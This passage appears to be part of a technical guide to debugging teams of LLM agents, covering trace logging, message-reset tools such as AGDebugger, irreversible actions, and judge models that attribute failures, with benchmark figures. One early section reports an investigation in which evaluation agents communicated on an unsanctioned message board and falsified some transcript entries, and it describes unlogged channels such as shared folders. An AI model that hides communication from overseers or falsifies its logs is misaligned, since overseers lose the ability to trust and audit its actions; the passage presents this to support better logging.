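A tool log records what a tool returned, which may be incomplete. Suppose the web surfer opens a table of presidents and gets a list that ends with Ronald Reagan. The log shows that the call succeeded, but not whether the table ended there or the browser had loaded only part of the page. The developer can visit the page to check, but it may have changed since the run. Saving a copy of the page with the tool call would let the developer find out which happened.

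Tools can also change things outside the team. Huo and colleagues give the examples of writing files, modifying database entries and calling external services. A log may show that an agent asked for a database update and received a confirmation, but not the state of the database afterwards. A checkpoint of the agents' state doesn't include the state of the database either.

In asynchronous teams, a message that appears earlier in the log may not have influenced a later one. Suppose one worker reports a wrong figure at 10:01 and another sends a wrong answer at 10:02. The second worker may have started its model call at 10:00 and never received the figure. Recording each agent's full input shows which messages it had when it acted. It also helps to record when each agent received a message and when it began its response, since a single step number does not record either time.

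Agents may also communicate through a channel that nobody is recording. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were supposed to work in isolation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an investigation for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. The investigators had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each covering a single agent's run, but these still left out a small fraction of the communication.

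The transcripts were not fully reliable either. Agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, so the recorded command was not the one the agent had run. All the falsification they saw was small-scale.

These agents had separate tasks and were not designed as a team, but agents in a team can also communicate through unrecorded channels. For example, two agents with access to the same folder can leave information there for each other. The trace may then show one agent writing a file and another reading it as unrelated tool calls, with no message between them. Recording file names and contents lets an investigator connect the two calls, and storing the log where agents cannot write to it makes the log harder to falsify.

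## Reading, editing and resending messages by hand

A trace shows only what the agents did. AGDebugger, a tool that Epperson and colleagues built for AutoGen teams, lets a developer find out what the agents would have done if one message had been different.

They designed it after interviewing five developers at Microsoft who had used AutoGen. The developers printed every message to the console, saved the output as one text file and read it after the run. A single task could produce more than 100 messages. The developers wanted breakpoints, places where a program pauses so that someone can inspect it, and a way to return to the last point where the agents were making progress.

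### A session with AGDebugger

AGDebugger displays the queue of waiting messages, the history of messages that the agents have already processed, and a diagram of the whole conversation. A developer examines a failed run in five steps:

1. **Pause the queue.** While the agents wait, the developer can send a new message to one of them or to the whole team.
2. **Step through the messages.** Each step delivers the next message in the queue and lets the recipient respond, much as a conventional debugger runs a program line by line.
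3. **Open the history.** It includes the agents' "thoughts", so the developer can compare what the web surfer meant to do with what it reported.
4. **Edit an old message and save it.** This returns the team to the moment before it processed that message. The developer can also reset without editing, to see what happens on a second try.
5. **Resume and compare the branches.** AGDebugger keeps the original run and draws the new one beside it.

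In the diagram, each branch is a column of small rectangles, one per message, and a horizontal dash marks where the new branch begins. The colours can show who sent each message, so a developer can quickly see whether the orchestrator now turns to the coder instead of the web surfer. On benchmark tasks, a tick or a cross shows whether the branch ended in the right answer.

### What a reset restores

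A developer can rewind an ordinary chatbot by deleting the last few messages, because its next reply depends only on the remaining text. Agents also have state outside the transcript. Suppose the web surfer has moved from the baseball team's page to one player's page. If the developer only shortens the transcript, the orchestrator will ask about the team's table while the browser still shows the player's page. The new run may then fail for a reason unrelated to the original failure.

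*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that change course during a task, similarly distinguishes an agent's context, which a developer can always cut back, from the outside world, which the developer can only partly restore.

AGDebugger therefore saves a checkpoint of each agent's state before the team processes a new message. Every agent must provide two functions, `save_state` and `load_state`. The executor keeps no state between programs, so its checkpoint is simple. The web surfer also has to save its page address and its position on the page. A simplified version might look like this:

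```python
class WebSurfer:
    def save_state(self):
        return {
            "messages": list(self.messages),
            "url": self.browser.url,
            "scroll": self.browser.scroll_position,
        }

    def load_state(self, state):
        self.messages = list(state["messages"])
        self.browser.open(state["url"])
        self.browser.scroll_to(state["scroll"])
```

If the developer resets to message 40, AGDebugger restores every agent from the checkpoint taken just before that message. It puts message 40 back into the queue, in its original or edited form. The old and new branches share messages 1 to 39, and the new branch has its own messages from 40 onwards.

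Epperson and colleagues call this a "good enough" policy. It does not restore programs running inside the web page or data on the website's server. For example, a page might sort a table without changing its address. If the developer resets to a point after the web surfer sorted the table, the browser will reopen the page with the rows in their default order, but the message history will still record the table as sorted. Epperson and colleagues expect agents to look at the page again and adjust, but an agent that trusted the old message would read the wrong row.

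Other systems save different things. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 of them. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves its own records, such as messages, intermediate results and pending steps. Coding tools such as Cline save the project's files. E2B, which provides isolated computers in the cloud, can save all the files and running programs on one of those computers. In simplified form, Wu and colleagues describe the state after a reset as a mixture of three parts:

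$$X_{\text{reset}}=(S,\; R,\; W)$$

Here $S$ is everything the checkpoint saved, as it was when it was saved. $R$ is the state of any component the checkpoint doesn't cover, which may be its current state or a reconstruction. $W$ is the outside world at the time of the reset. In the sorted-table example, the page address belongs to $S$, the order of the rows to $R$, and the website's server to $W$.

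Saving more in each checkpoint is becoming practical. *DeltaBox* (Xu, 2026) describes a system that records only the changes between checkpoints and restores an agent's files and running programs in 1.86 milliseconds on average. Such a system could include the row order in the checkpoint. Restoring a checkpoint would still not undo anything in the outside world, however much it covers.

### Editing the Yankees run

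In the Yankees question, the agents had to find the player with the most walks on the 1977 team and report his at bats. People who read the trace for Epperson and colleagues found several errors. The web surfer reached the right page but misread the table of statistics. The orchestrator's instructions were too general and left out sorting the table. The agents also tended to return the figures for a famous player on that team instead of the correct player's.

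The orchestrator had asked the web surfer to identify the player with the most walks and give his at bats. With an unsorted table, the web surfer has to compare every number in the walks column, pick the largest and then read along that row. The study's participants tried different ways of making this easier:

| Type of edit | Example | What a success would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Add detail | Sort the batting table by walks, highest first, and report the at bats in the first row | The original instruction was too vague |
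| Simplify | Identify the player with the most walks, and leave the at bats for later | The web surfer struggled with a request in two parts |
| Change the plan | Look for a Python library that provides baseball statistics | Searching the web was a poor approach |

One participant told the agents to sort the table before returning a result, and the team then gave the right answer. This suggests that the orchestrator's instruction was a cause of the failure. The web surfer may also be partly at fault, since a more capable one might have succeeded with the original request. If the web surfer had sorted the table and still reported the wrong number, the developer would have had reason to check how it reads tables.

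The edit fixes only this run. To prevent the error in future runs, the developer would have to change the orchestrator's own instructions, perhaps by telling it to ask for a sort whenever it needs the highest value in a table, and then test the change on other questions.

An edit can also reveal too much. A developer who already knows the answer could name the player in the message. The run would probably succeed, but it would show only that the team can look up a player by name.

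### What the AGDebugger study can show

Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger in two parts, with different participants in each. All of them worked at Microsoft.

In the first part, six people each examined two failed runs, one on the Yankees question and one on presidents' birthplaces. They used AGDebugger for one run and a reduced version, without resets or the diagram, for the other. They had 15 minutes per run and spent about 10 of them reading before trying any edits. They described the errors equally well with both versions, so there is no sign that editing helped them find errors in that time. Five of the six still preferred the full tool, mainly because it let them edit messages.

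In the second part, eight people had 30 minutes to make one of the two runs succeed, starting with a list of the errors the first group had found. Everyone edited at least one message. Together they made 24 edits, of which 14 added detail, five simplified an instruction and five changed the plan. Nobody changed an agent's settings, apparently because they worried about breaking an agent they didn't know well.

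Two of the eight got the right answer, one by telling the agents to sort the table and the other by telling them to write code instead of searching the web. Both had edited messages near the start of the conversation. On average, the participants rated message resets 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the diagram and the ability to send new messages 4.1 each.

This is reasonable evidence that developers can learn to use resets quickly and like having them, but weak evidence about how often editing works. Two of eight people succeeded, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 65% for the success rate. The second part had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether people would have done worse without the tool. The participants worked for the company that built the tool, which may have raised their ratings.

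The apparent advantage of early edits is based on only two people. The categories of edit are also loosely defined. Epperson and colleagues count the successful instruction to sort the table as a simplification, but use a very similar message as an example of added detail.

The test was also hard. The researchers chose these questions because the team of agents consistently got them wrong, and half an hour left little time for repeated runs. Developers debugging their own agents would have more time and would know them better.

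### Tools that make the trace easier to read

The first group spent most of its time reading, and later tools are meant to reduce that time. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) summarises a team's behaviour at several levels of detail. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) brings breakpoints and a history of file changes to agents that write software. VibeTrace, from *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026), draws a coding agent's run as a flow chart. Each paper compares its tool with ordinary logs.

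| Tool | Tested on | Participants | Result with the tool | Result with logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLLS | A team, Magentic-One | 12 developers, who each used both | 3.67 failures reported per person | 2.25 |
| AgentStepper | Three single agents | 12 students and doctoral candidates, in two groups | Bug found in 6 of 10 attempts | 2 of 12 |
| VibeTrace | A coding agent that can call subagents | 20 users of coding agents, who each used both | 95% of questions answered correctly | 76% |

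DiLLS is the only one of the three that its designers tested on a conventional agent team. Its top level lists each plan the team tried, the actions in the plan, and whether each action succeeded, failed or never started. Selecting an action opens a summary of the operations within it, and selecting an operation opens the raw log. A developer can therefore find the plan where the team got stuck without reading all the messages before it.

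Sheng and colleagues asked participants to examine Magentic-One's runs on four GAIA questions it had answered wrongly, with 20 minutes for each run. Participants reported more failures with DiLLS than with logs, especially skipped actions and poor plans. Their confidence in their findings was also higher, at 4.50 out of 5 compared with 3.42. They agreed more as well. With DiLLS, 58% of the failures were found by all three people who examined the same run, compared with 20% with logs.

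These results don't show that the diagnoses were right. Sheng and colleagues had no correct list of failures to compare them with, and nobody tested a repair. Some of the additional failures may have been harmless. The agreement could also come from the summaries, because three people who read the same mistaken summary may make the same mistake.

DiLLS's summaries rely partly on the agents' own assessments of their progress. In one run, the agents found the address of an article under a new plan but again failed to get the information they needed. They recorded this as progress, although they had done no better than under the previous plan. One participant noticed the mismatch, checked the details and concluded that the agents had not taken their earlier attempts into account. A developer who trusted the progress marker would have missed this. *MUSE* (2026) points out that DiLLS also produces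 its summary only after a failure. MUSE, a tool for data-science agents, updates its summary during the run so that a person can step in earlier.

AgentStepper focuses on how an agent's actions affect files, which messages can hide. It saves a version of the project after every tool call and shows what changed. In one test run, an agent called a tool to edit some code. A bug prevented the edit, but the tool reported success, so the log looked fine. AgentStepper's change history showed that the file had not changed.

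A developer can also pause an agent before or after any model request or tool call and edit its input or output. Hutter and Pradel added the tool to three existing agents by changing 39 to 42 lines of code in each. Participants in their study examined finished runs, so the results support the display and the change history more than the live editing.

AgentStepper made little difference to how well people understood a run in general, with median scores of 67% with the tool and 64% without it. The improvement in finding bugs was much larger, from 2 of 12 without the tool to 6 of 10 with it. Hutter and Pradel report this improvement as statistically significant, but the sample is too small to be sure. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

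VibeTrace shows each subtask as a card containing a flow chart of the agent's actions, with failed actions in red. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about what had happened in a run and what had gone wrong. They averaged 44.0 seconds per question with VibeTrace and 99.7 seconds with logs. Eight experienced users who worked with the full system gave it 85.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire.

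A red mark shows where an action failed, but not whether the failure mattered. One of these users saw three red marks in a run meant to produce a web page. The first marked a search tool's rate limit, which did no lasting damage. Both of the others appeared because the agent lacked permission to use the file-writing tool, so it tried to save its notes in ways that could not work.

Users of VibeTrace can also return to an earlier action, give the agent new guidance and compare the two branches. The system turns successful corrections into written "skills" for later tasks. In a test on 20 software problems, the agent's success rate rose from 65% to 68%. The feedback came from a program that sent stock comments, so the test shows little about what people's corrections would achieve.

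### Emails and other actions that a reset cannot undo

The Yankees question only requires the team to look things up, so repeating part of the run does no harm. But if a team sends an email, AGDebugger can restore the agents to the moment before they sent it, while the recipient still has the message. If the developer then resumes the run, the agents may send another. LangGraph has the same problem because, as Wu and colleagues describe, it repeats later tool calls after a return to an earlier checkpoint.

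The repeated action can also distort the diagnosis. Suppose a team of scheduling agents emails a client, who replies while the developer is reading the trace. After the reset, the agents find a reply to an email they have no record of sending. The run may now succeed because of the reply, even if the developer's edit had no effect.

*Revisable by Design* classifies actions partly by how a person or program could make up for them. An agent can follow a mistaken email with a correction, or cancel a ticket and pay a fee. Other actions have no remedy, or one that costs too much. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which covers agents that operate graphical interfaces, proposes a warning before each reset. The warning lists the steps that the system would restore or repeat, and marks the effects that it cannot make up for automatically. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) mentions ACRFence, which records irreversible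 effects and uses the record to restrict what the agent can retry.

Such safeguards are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back.

The safest option is to debug the team where its actions have no real effects. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated phone with email, chat, calendar and shopping apps. The software labels each tool as either read-only or able to change information. A developer can jump back to an earlier event, edit the agent's thought or tool call, and replay the scenario without contacting real people. But the contacts and messages are artificial, so a failure that depends on how a real person or service responds may not appear.

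If no simulation exists, a developer can pause the team before any tool call that changes something. AgentStepper lets the developer replace that call with a harmless one and then edit the result. For example, an agent can receive confirmation that an email was sent when none was. The rest of the run can then continue, but this doesn't test whether the real email tool works.

### Edits that the agents ignore

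Editing a message does not always change what the agents do. Each agent's context grows as the conversation continues, so a late edit may be one new sentence among dozens of older messages. Epperson and colleagues suggest that the model may attend more to the older messages. After several failed edits, one of their participants used capital letters to tell the agents not to summarise the whole page.

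An edit can also ask an agent to do something it can't do. Some participants told the web surfer to visit three websites and then report back, but it performs only one action per instruction. This edit could fail even if the developer was right that the team needed more sources.

A developer should therefore check in the next few messages that the agents carried out the edit. If they ignored it, editing the message where the mistaken instruction first appears may work better, because the new branch will then leave out the later messages that repeat it. However, after an earlier reset the agents repeat more of the run, so more things can change for reasons unrelated to the edit.

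### Mistaking a lucky rerun for a fix

A rerun can succeed by chance. Suppose a team gets the right answer in 20% of reruns from a certain point, with no changes at all. A developer tries five edits there, none of which has any effect. The probability that at least one of the five runs succeeds is

$$1-0.8^5\approx 0.67$$

The developer would therefore have a two-in-three chance of mistaking a useless edit for a fix. Several people in the AGDebugger study made five edits each. A lucky success was less likely there because the team had consistently failed both questions, but many real faults appear only some of the time. *InconLens* (2026) notes that AGDebugger, DiLLS and AgentStepper examine individual runs and do not show how an agent's behaviour varies when it repeats a task.

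Epperson and colleagues recommend running the same edit several times. The developer should also rerun the unedited message several times, which AGDebugger allows by resetting without a change. Suppose the team fails in all five reruns with the original message and succeeds in four of five with the edited one. If the edit made no difference, the four successes in the ten reruns would all come from the edited message only about 2% of the time. The developer should leave out the run that first made the edit look promising, because that success prompted the test.

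Testing one suspicion about one message this way takes ten reruns. Ma and colleagues consider debugging by hand hard to scale for similar reasons, and their system chooses and tests the changes automatically.

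## Having a language model read the trace

Testing one suspicion by hand can take ten reruns, and the developer first needs a suspicion to test. A *judge model*, a language model that reads a trace and names the agent and step responsible for the failure, can suggest one without rerunning the team. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a judge on Who&When, and later papers use them as the standard comparison.

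### Three reading procedures

In *whole-trace reading*, which papers call all-at-once, the judge receives the task and the complete trace in one request. It returns an agent's name, a step number and a reason. In the earlier five-step run about presidents' birthplaces, the judge would see the web surfer's list, the verifier's approval and the final answer together. It could identify that the coder had calculated correctly from an incomplete list.

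In *step-by-step reading*, the judge first receives only the task and step 1, and outputs whether that step contains an error that could hinder the solution. If the output is no, the program adds step 2 and runs the judge again. The first yes ends the search, and the program returns that step and the agent that took it. The judge doesn't receive later steps, so it can't determine whether an error affected the outcome. For example, if it could recall that Lincoln was born in Kentucky, it might flag the orchestrator's harmless guess in step 1. The prompt includes an instruction not to be overly critical, but the chance of a false alarm still grows with each step. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps has only a 14% chance of reaching step 40 without a false alarm.

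In *binary search*, the judge reads the trace and chooses the half more likely to contain the most critical mistake. The program discards the other half, and the judge chooses again from what remains until one step is left. A run of 130 steps takes up to eight choices, and the judge cannot reverse any of them. If each choice has an 80% chance of being right, all eight will be right only 17% of the time.

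The procedures also differ in cost. For a trace of $n$ steps that average $T$ tokens each, and leaving out the instructions, the judge reads about this many tokens:

$$\text{whole trace: } nT \qquad \text{binary search: } 2nT \qquad \text{step by step: at most } \frac{n(n+1)}{2}\,T$$

If a trace has 50 steps of 300 tokens each, the judge reads 15,000 tokens in whole-trace reading and 30,000 in binary search. Step-by-step reading takes up to 382,500 tokens because the judge rereads everything so far at each step.

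### GPT-4o's results in 2025

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the main judge. These are its results when it did not have the correct answer to the task:

| Procedure | Agent, Magentic-One runs | Step, Magentic-One runs | Agent, CaptainAgent runs | Step, CaptainAgent runs | Tokens per Magentic-One run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% | – |
| Whole trace | 53.4% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 13.5% | 17,106 |
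| Step by step | 32.8% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 15.3% | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% | 34,659 |

Whole-trace reading named the right agent far more often than chance, but no procedure was much use for finding the step. On the CaptainAgent runs, all three did worse at this than a random guess. On the Magentic-One runs, scores of 3.5% and 8.8% represent about two and five correct answers. Giving GPT-4o the correct answer to the task helped most on the CaptainAgent runs, where it raised step-by-step reading's accuracy at finding the step to 25.5%.

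Zhang and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off. A judge has to compare the agents' behaviour over the whole run to decide which one was responsible, but finding the exact step depends on a detail that is easier to spot in a short extract than in a long log. The procedures ranked mostly the same with other models, which supports this explanation better than a difference of three runs does.

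When the model read the whole trace at once, it named a step within five steps of the labelled one in 43.1% of the Magentic-One runs, compared with 33.6% when it read step by step. That accuracy may be good enough for a developer who will read the surrounding messages anyway.

All three procedures were less accurate on longer traces. Zhang and colleagues sorted the Magentic-One runs into five groups by length, from 5–17 steps to 93–130. Step-level accuracy fell faster than agent-level accuracy and was close to zero in the longest group. Accuracy declined most sharply for step-by-step reading, probably because a longer run gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm before it reaches the real error.

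They also tried a hybrid, in which the judge first reads the whole trace to name an agent, then checks only that agent's steps one at a time. This raised step-level accuracy on the Magentic-One runs from 7.9% for step-by-step reading alone to 12.3% (both figures average the tests with and without the correct answer). The hybrid used 149,177 tokens per run, almost nine times as many as whole-trace reading. If the first stage names the wrong agent, for example by blaming the orchestrator for the web surfer's mistake, the second stage never examines the step where the mistake happened.

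The judge's verdicts were more useful in total than individually. Zhang and colleagues counted how often the judge blamed each agent across the Magentic-One runs under each of the three procedures. The web surfer came first under all three, as it did in the labels, and two of the three also had the same top two agents as the labels. Totals can be right even when many individual verdicts are wrong, because a run wrongly blamed on the web surfer may offset one wrongly blamed on the orchestrator. A developer with dozens of failed runs can use the totals to decide which agent to improve first. But this is a lenient test, because a judge that blamed the web surfer every time would also have ranked it first.

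### Numbering the steps

Part of the poor step-level performance came from Zhang and colleagues' whole-trace prompt, which did not number the steps, so the judge had to count them. When Ma and colleagues repeated the test, GPT-4o returned a step number past the last step in 13.8% of the Magentic-One runs and 20.6% of the CaptainAgent runs, even though the CaptainAgent runs have at most 10 steps.

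They numbered each step in the prompt, then added the guidelines that the human annotators had followed, so that the judge would apply the same rules. The scores below are step-level accuracy when the judge had the correct answer to the task.

| Prompt and judge | Magentic-One runs | CaptainAgent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, GPT-4o | 6.0% | 15.3% |
| Numbered steps, GPT-4o | 20.7% | 40.5% |
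| Numbered steps and guidelines, GPT-4o | 23.6% | 35.5% |
| Numbered steps and guidelines, GPT-5 | 23.6% | 45.8% |

Most of the gain came from numbering the messages. Adding the guidelines raised accuracy on the Magentic-One runs by about three points, no more than the variation between repeated tests, but lowered it on the CaptainAgent runs. Agent-level accuracy changed little throughout, as we would expect if GPT-4o had often recognised the right message but miscounted its position.

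This weakens the case for a trade-off between the big picture and the detail. In step-by-step reading and binary search, the program keeps track of the step numbers, so the judge doesn't have to count. Some of their advantage at the step level may come from this rather than from the shorter extracts. Numbering the steps is worthwhile for anyone building a judge, since it takes almost no effort.

### Newer models on the same traces

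In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave seven newer models the failed traces from Who&When, without the correct answers, and asked each to identify the critical step. They report only exact step-level accuracy, not how often a model named the right agent.

| Model | Magentic-One runs | CaptainAgent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.7% | 46.8% |
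| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.0% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.2% | 42.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 15.5% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.8% | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.1% | 29.4% |

All seven did much better than GPT-4o had with the original prompt. The best still missed the labelled step in nearly three-quarters of the Magentic-One runs, though some of those labels are doubtful. Claude Opus 4.6's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is only four Magentic-One runs, at 1.7 percentage points per run. Stronger models have come out since this test, so the figures are probably somewhat low for late 2026.

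The choice of procedure still makes a large difference. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) used GPT-5 as the judge for all three procedures. When the judge was not given the correct answer, whole-trace reading found the step in 4.6% of the Magentic-One runs, step-by-step reading in 18.4% and binary search in 21.8%. On the CaptainAgent runs, binary search found it in 41.8% and step-by-step reading in 24.3%. The paper concludes that the judge's ability matters more than the procedure, but its results suggest that both matter, since GPT-5 was almost five times as accurate on the Magentic-One runs with binary search as with whole-trace reading.

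Binary search may have gained the most from a better model because its errors compound. If the chance of a correct choice rises from 80% to 90%, the chance of eight correct choices in a row rises from 17% to 43%.

GPT-5's low score for whole-trace reading is harder to explain. It scored 9.2% on the Magentic-One runs when given the correct answer, while Ma and colleagues got 23.6% from a version of GPT-5 with their numbered prompt. The difference in prompts is the most likely reason, although the two tests may also have used different versions of the model. A score for GPT-5 as a judge is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt.

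A model's internal activity may also contain information about the error that is missing from its answer. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, to find the failing step. With a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, a probe found the step in 47.6% of algorithm-generated runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. The result is promising for developers who can run an open model themselves. But a probe learns from labelled runs, so it may partly have learned where errors usually occur rather than how to recognise them.

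### TRAJDEBUG: following each error to the end of the run

A judge that stops at the first error will often stop too early, because failed runs contain many errors. Qi and colleagues asked three annotators to mark every error in 50 failed runs from Who&When and another benchmark. All three agreed on 381 errors, or 7.6 per run. Excluding the one critical error in each run, the agents later repaired 62% of these errors. Another 7% went unrepaired but had no effect, such as a wrong count of search results that no agent used.

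Their method, TRAJDEBUG, therefore checks what became of each error:

1. The judge examines each step for statements or actions that contradict something else in the trace. It has to quote both the mistake and the instruction, result or earlier statement that it contradicts. If it can't quote both, the program drops the error. To save space, the judge reads recent steps in detail and older ones as summaries.
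2. The judge groups errors that contradict the same thing and decides whether the agents later corrected them. It keeps errors that affected the outcome, along with those whose repair took up more than half of the run.
3. From the remaining candidates, the judge picks the one that best explains the failure.

In the birthplaces run, this should remove the orchestrator's guess about Lincoln, because nothing in the final answer depends on it.

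Qi and colleagues give a real example in which a single agent changes a customer's flights. The agent forgets an insurance fee at step 13, which makes its cost estimates wrong. At step 25 it offers to upgrade one of two flights to business class, although the airline requires all flights in a reservation to be in the same class. It then spends most of the remaining steps trying to fix payments that fail because the upgrade is impossible. TRAJDEBUG found nine distinct errors, kept four as candidates and chose step 25, which matched the human label. A judge that stopped at the first error would not have reached step 25.

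TRAJDEBUG used Qwen3-235B as its judge. On the Magentic-One runs it found the step 22.4% of the time, compared with 17.2% when the same model read the whole trace in one request, a difference of three runs out of 58. On the CaptainAgent runs it scored 48.4% against 42.1%, a difference of eight runs out of 126. The average improvement over seven sets of runs, most of them from single agents, was larger, from 25.7% to 34.1%. The method probably helps, but its advantage on teams is small. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than TRAJDEBUG on the Magentic-One runs with a single request.

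The summaries appear to be essential to the method. When Qi and colleagues replaced them with text cut off at a fixed length, accuracy on a set of customer-service runs fell from 52.8% to 20.0%. Accuracy was 42.8% with all three parts of the method removed, so the other two parts lowered accuracy when they had to work from truncated text.

They also gave the diagnoses to an agent before it retried its failed tasks. Its average success rate over three sets of tasks rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. But a simple diagnosis from a single request raised it to 87.3%, and they did not test a retry without feedback. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from having any diagnosis, or from trying again.

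A simpler option is to shorten the trace and leave the judge as it is. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents DuoTrace, which selects the parts of a trace that look relevant and keeps enough context to show how an error began. This improved all six attribution methods in the paper's tests. GPT-5 improved the most, by 17.9 points at the agent level and 13.6 at the step level.

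### AgenTracer: training a model on labelled failures

General-purpose models have seen few failed runs with the decisive error marked, and experts need about half an hour to label each run. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the group behind Who&When) automatically produced more than 2,000 labelled runs from six agent systems and six sets of coding, mathematics and general tasks.

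Two methods were used to label the step containing the decisive error. For a failed run, a language model is given the correct answer and, starting at the first step, proposes a small correction that doesn't reveal it. The system then runs again from that point. If it still fails, the model moves on to the next step, until a correction leads to success. The step where that happens is labeled as the decisive error. For a successful run, a program corrupts the action at a randomly chosen step and lets the run continue. If the run then fails, the corrupted step is labeled as the decisive error.

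These labels come from reruns, unlike those in Who&When, but they can still be wrong. The procedure accepts the first success as proof, so one lucky rerun can put the label on the wrong step. After the program corrupts a step, the run may also fail for a reason unrelated to the corruption.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the labels to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. The model reads a whole trace, proposes an agent and a step, and receives a reward:

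$$R = F\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat t-t^*)^2}{2}\right)+\tfrac{1}{2}A\right]$$

Here $\hat t$ is the step the model named and $t^*$ is the labelled step. $A$ is 1 if the model named the right agent and 0 otherwise, and $F$ is 1 only if the answer has the required format. Naming the right agent and step earns 1. If the agent is right, a step that is off by one earns 0.80 and a step that is off by three earns about 0.51. This partial credit lets the model learn from answers that are nearly right.

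On Who&When, without the correct answers, the results were:

| Model | Agent, Magentic-One runs | Step, Magentic-One runs | Agent, CaptainAgent runs | Step, CaptainAgent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 39.5% | 3.5% | 60.3% | 5.6% |
| AgenTracer-8B | 63.8% | 20.7% | 63.7% | 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 19.0% | 51.1% | 38.8% |

Training turned a model that could hardly find the step that caused a failure into AgenTracer-8B, which matched Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model from 2025. AgenTracer-8B found the step in one more of the Magentic-One runs than Claude Sonnet 4 did, and in slightly fewer of the others. Its lead was larger on held-out runs from its own dataset. In mathematics, for example, it scored 57.6% against 46.0%. Those runs were easier for it because it had learned from runs produced and labelled in the same way.

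Other researchers cannot repeat the Who&When test because AgenTracer-8B's weights are not public. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) instead compared the published scores with the best rule that ignores the content of the trace, such as always naming the first step. On the CaptainAgent runs, the model was 21 points better than the rule, which is clearly more than chance. On the Magentic-One runs, it was about 9 points better, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 points worse to 21 points better. The published result therefore doesn't establish that the model gains anything from reading these longer traces.

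Its explanations may still be useful. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave them to three agent systems as feedback on failed attempts, and performance rose by 4.8% to 14.2% over three rounds. CRITIC, a general method for self-correction, made one of the systems worse on the GAIA benchmark, even when CRITIC used the larger GPT-4.1.

### CHIEF: turning the trace into a causal graph

A trace lists messages in order, but an error often passes between steps far apart. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIEF, a method that recovers the connections between such steps before looking for the error. CHIEF doesn't require training or reruns.

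A language model first divides the run into subtasks, using worked solutions to similar questions as examples, and checks the division against the log. For each agent in a subtask, it records what the agent observed, thought and did, and the result. It then draws links between subtasks, between agents, and between steps where one uses another's output. In the birthplaces run, one link would connect the web surfer's list to the coder's calculation.

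Next, the model writes a "virtual oracle" for each subtask, a description of what success would have looked like. It includes the goal, what the subtask needs from earlier work, the evidence to check and the criteria for accepting the result. For the list of birthplaces, a criterion might be that every president appears. CHIEF works backwards through the subtasks to find those that did not match their oracles, then looks for suspicious agents within them, then for suspicious steps.

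The last stage separates causes from consequences:

- If a step received sound input and produced a bad result, CHIEF blames that step. If the input was already wrong, it follows the links back to where the data first became wrong.
- If the team went round in circles, CHIEF checks whether the orchestrator changed its approach. An orchestrator that repeats the same instruction despite errors is responsible. If it tries sensible alternatives and the other agent keeps failing, the other agent is responsible.
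- If a later step corrected an error, CHIEF drops it.

The oracle for the list would detect that Honolulu is missing, and the data link would show that the coder was not at fault. Wang and colleagues call this stage counterfactual, but the model only reasons about what would have happened, and nobody reruns the team to check.

CHIEF, using DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge without being given the correct answer, correctly identified the agent at fault in 72.4% of the Magentic-One runs and the step in 29.3%. On the CaptainAgent runs, it identified the agent in 68.8% and the step in 45.6%. It used about 55,000 tokens per Magentic-One run, fewer than step-by-step reading.

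When Wang and colleagues asked the model to find the error from the graph, without the oracles or the final stage, it named the right agent in 37.9% of the Magentic-One runs, compared with 50.0% for ordinary whole-trace reading. The full method reached 77.6% in the same test, where the judge had the correct answer. They suggest that the dense graph overloaded the model without the other stages to narrow its search.

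Qi and colleagues got lower scores when they tested CHIEF with Qwen3-235B and without the correct answer. CHIEF found the step in 19.0% of the Magentic-One runs and 41.3% of the CaptainAgent runs. The same model scored 17.2% and 42.1% when it read the whole trace in one request, so the graph made almost no difference with this judge. On long programming runs, CHIEF did much worse, scoring 2.3% against 17.4% for a single request. This may be because its worked solutions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, which offer little guidance on dividing up a programming task.

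The choice of model explains some of the gap between the two papers. Wang and colleagues also saw lower accuracy with a version of Qwen3-235B than with DeepSeek-V3.2. Whether CHIEF is worth using may depend on the judge, so a developer should compare it with a single request to the same model before adopting it. Wang and colleagues also warn that an invented link in the graph can carry through to the final diagnosis.

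### AgentScope: checking the trace against expected behaviour

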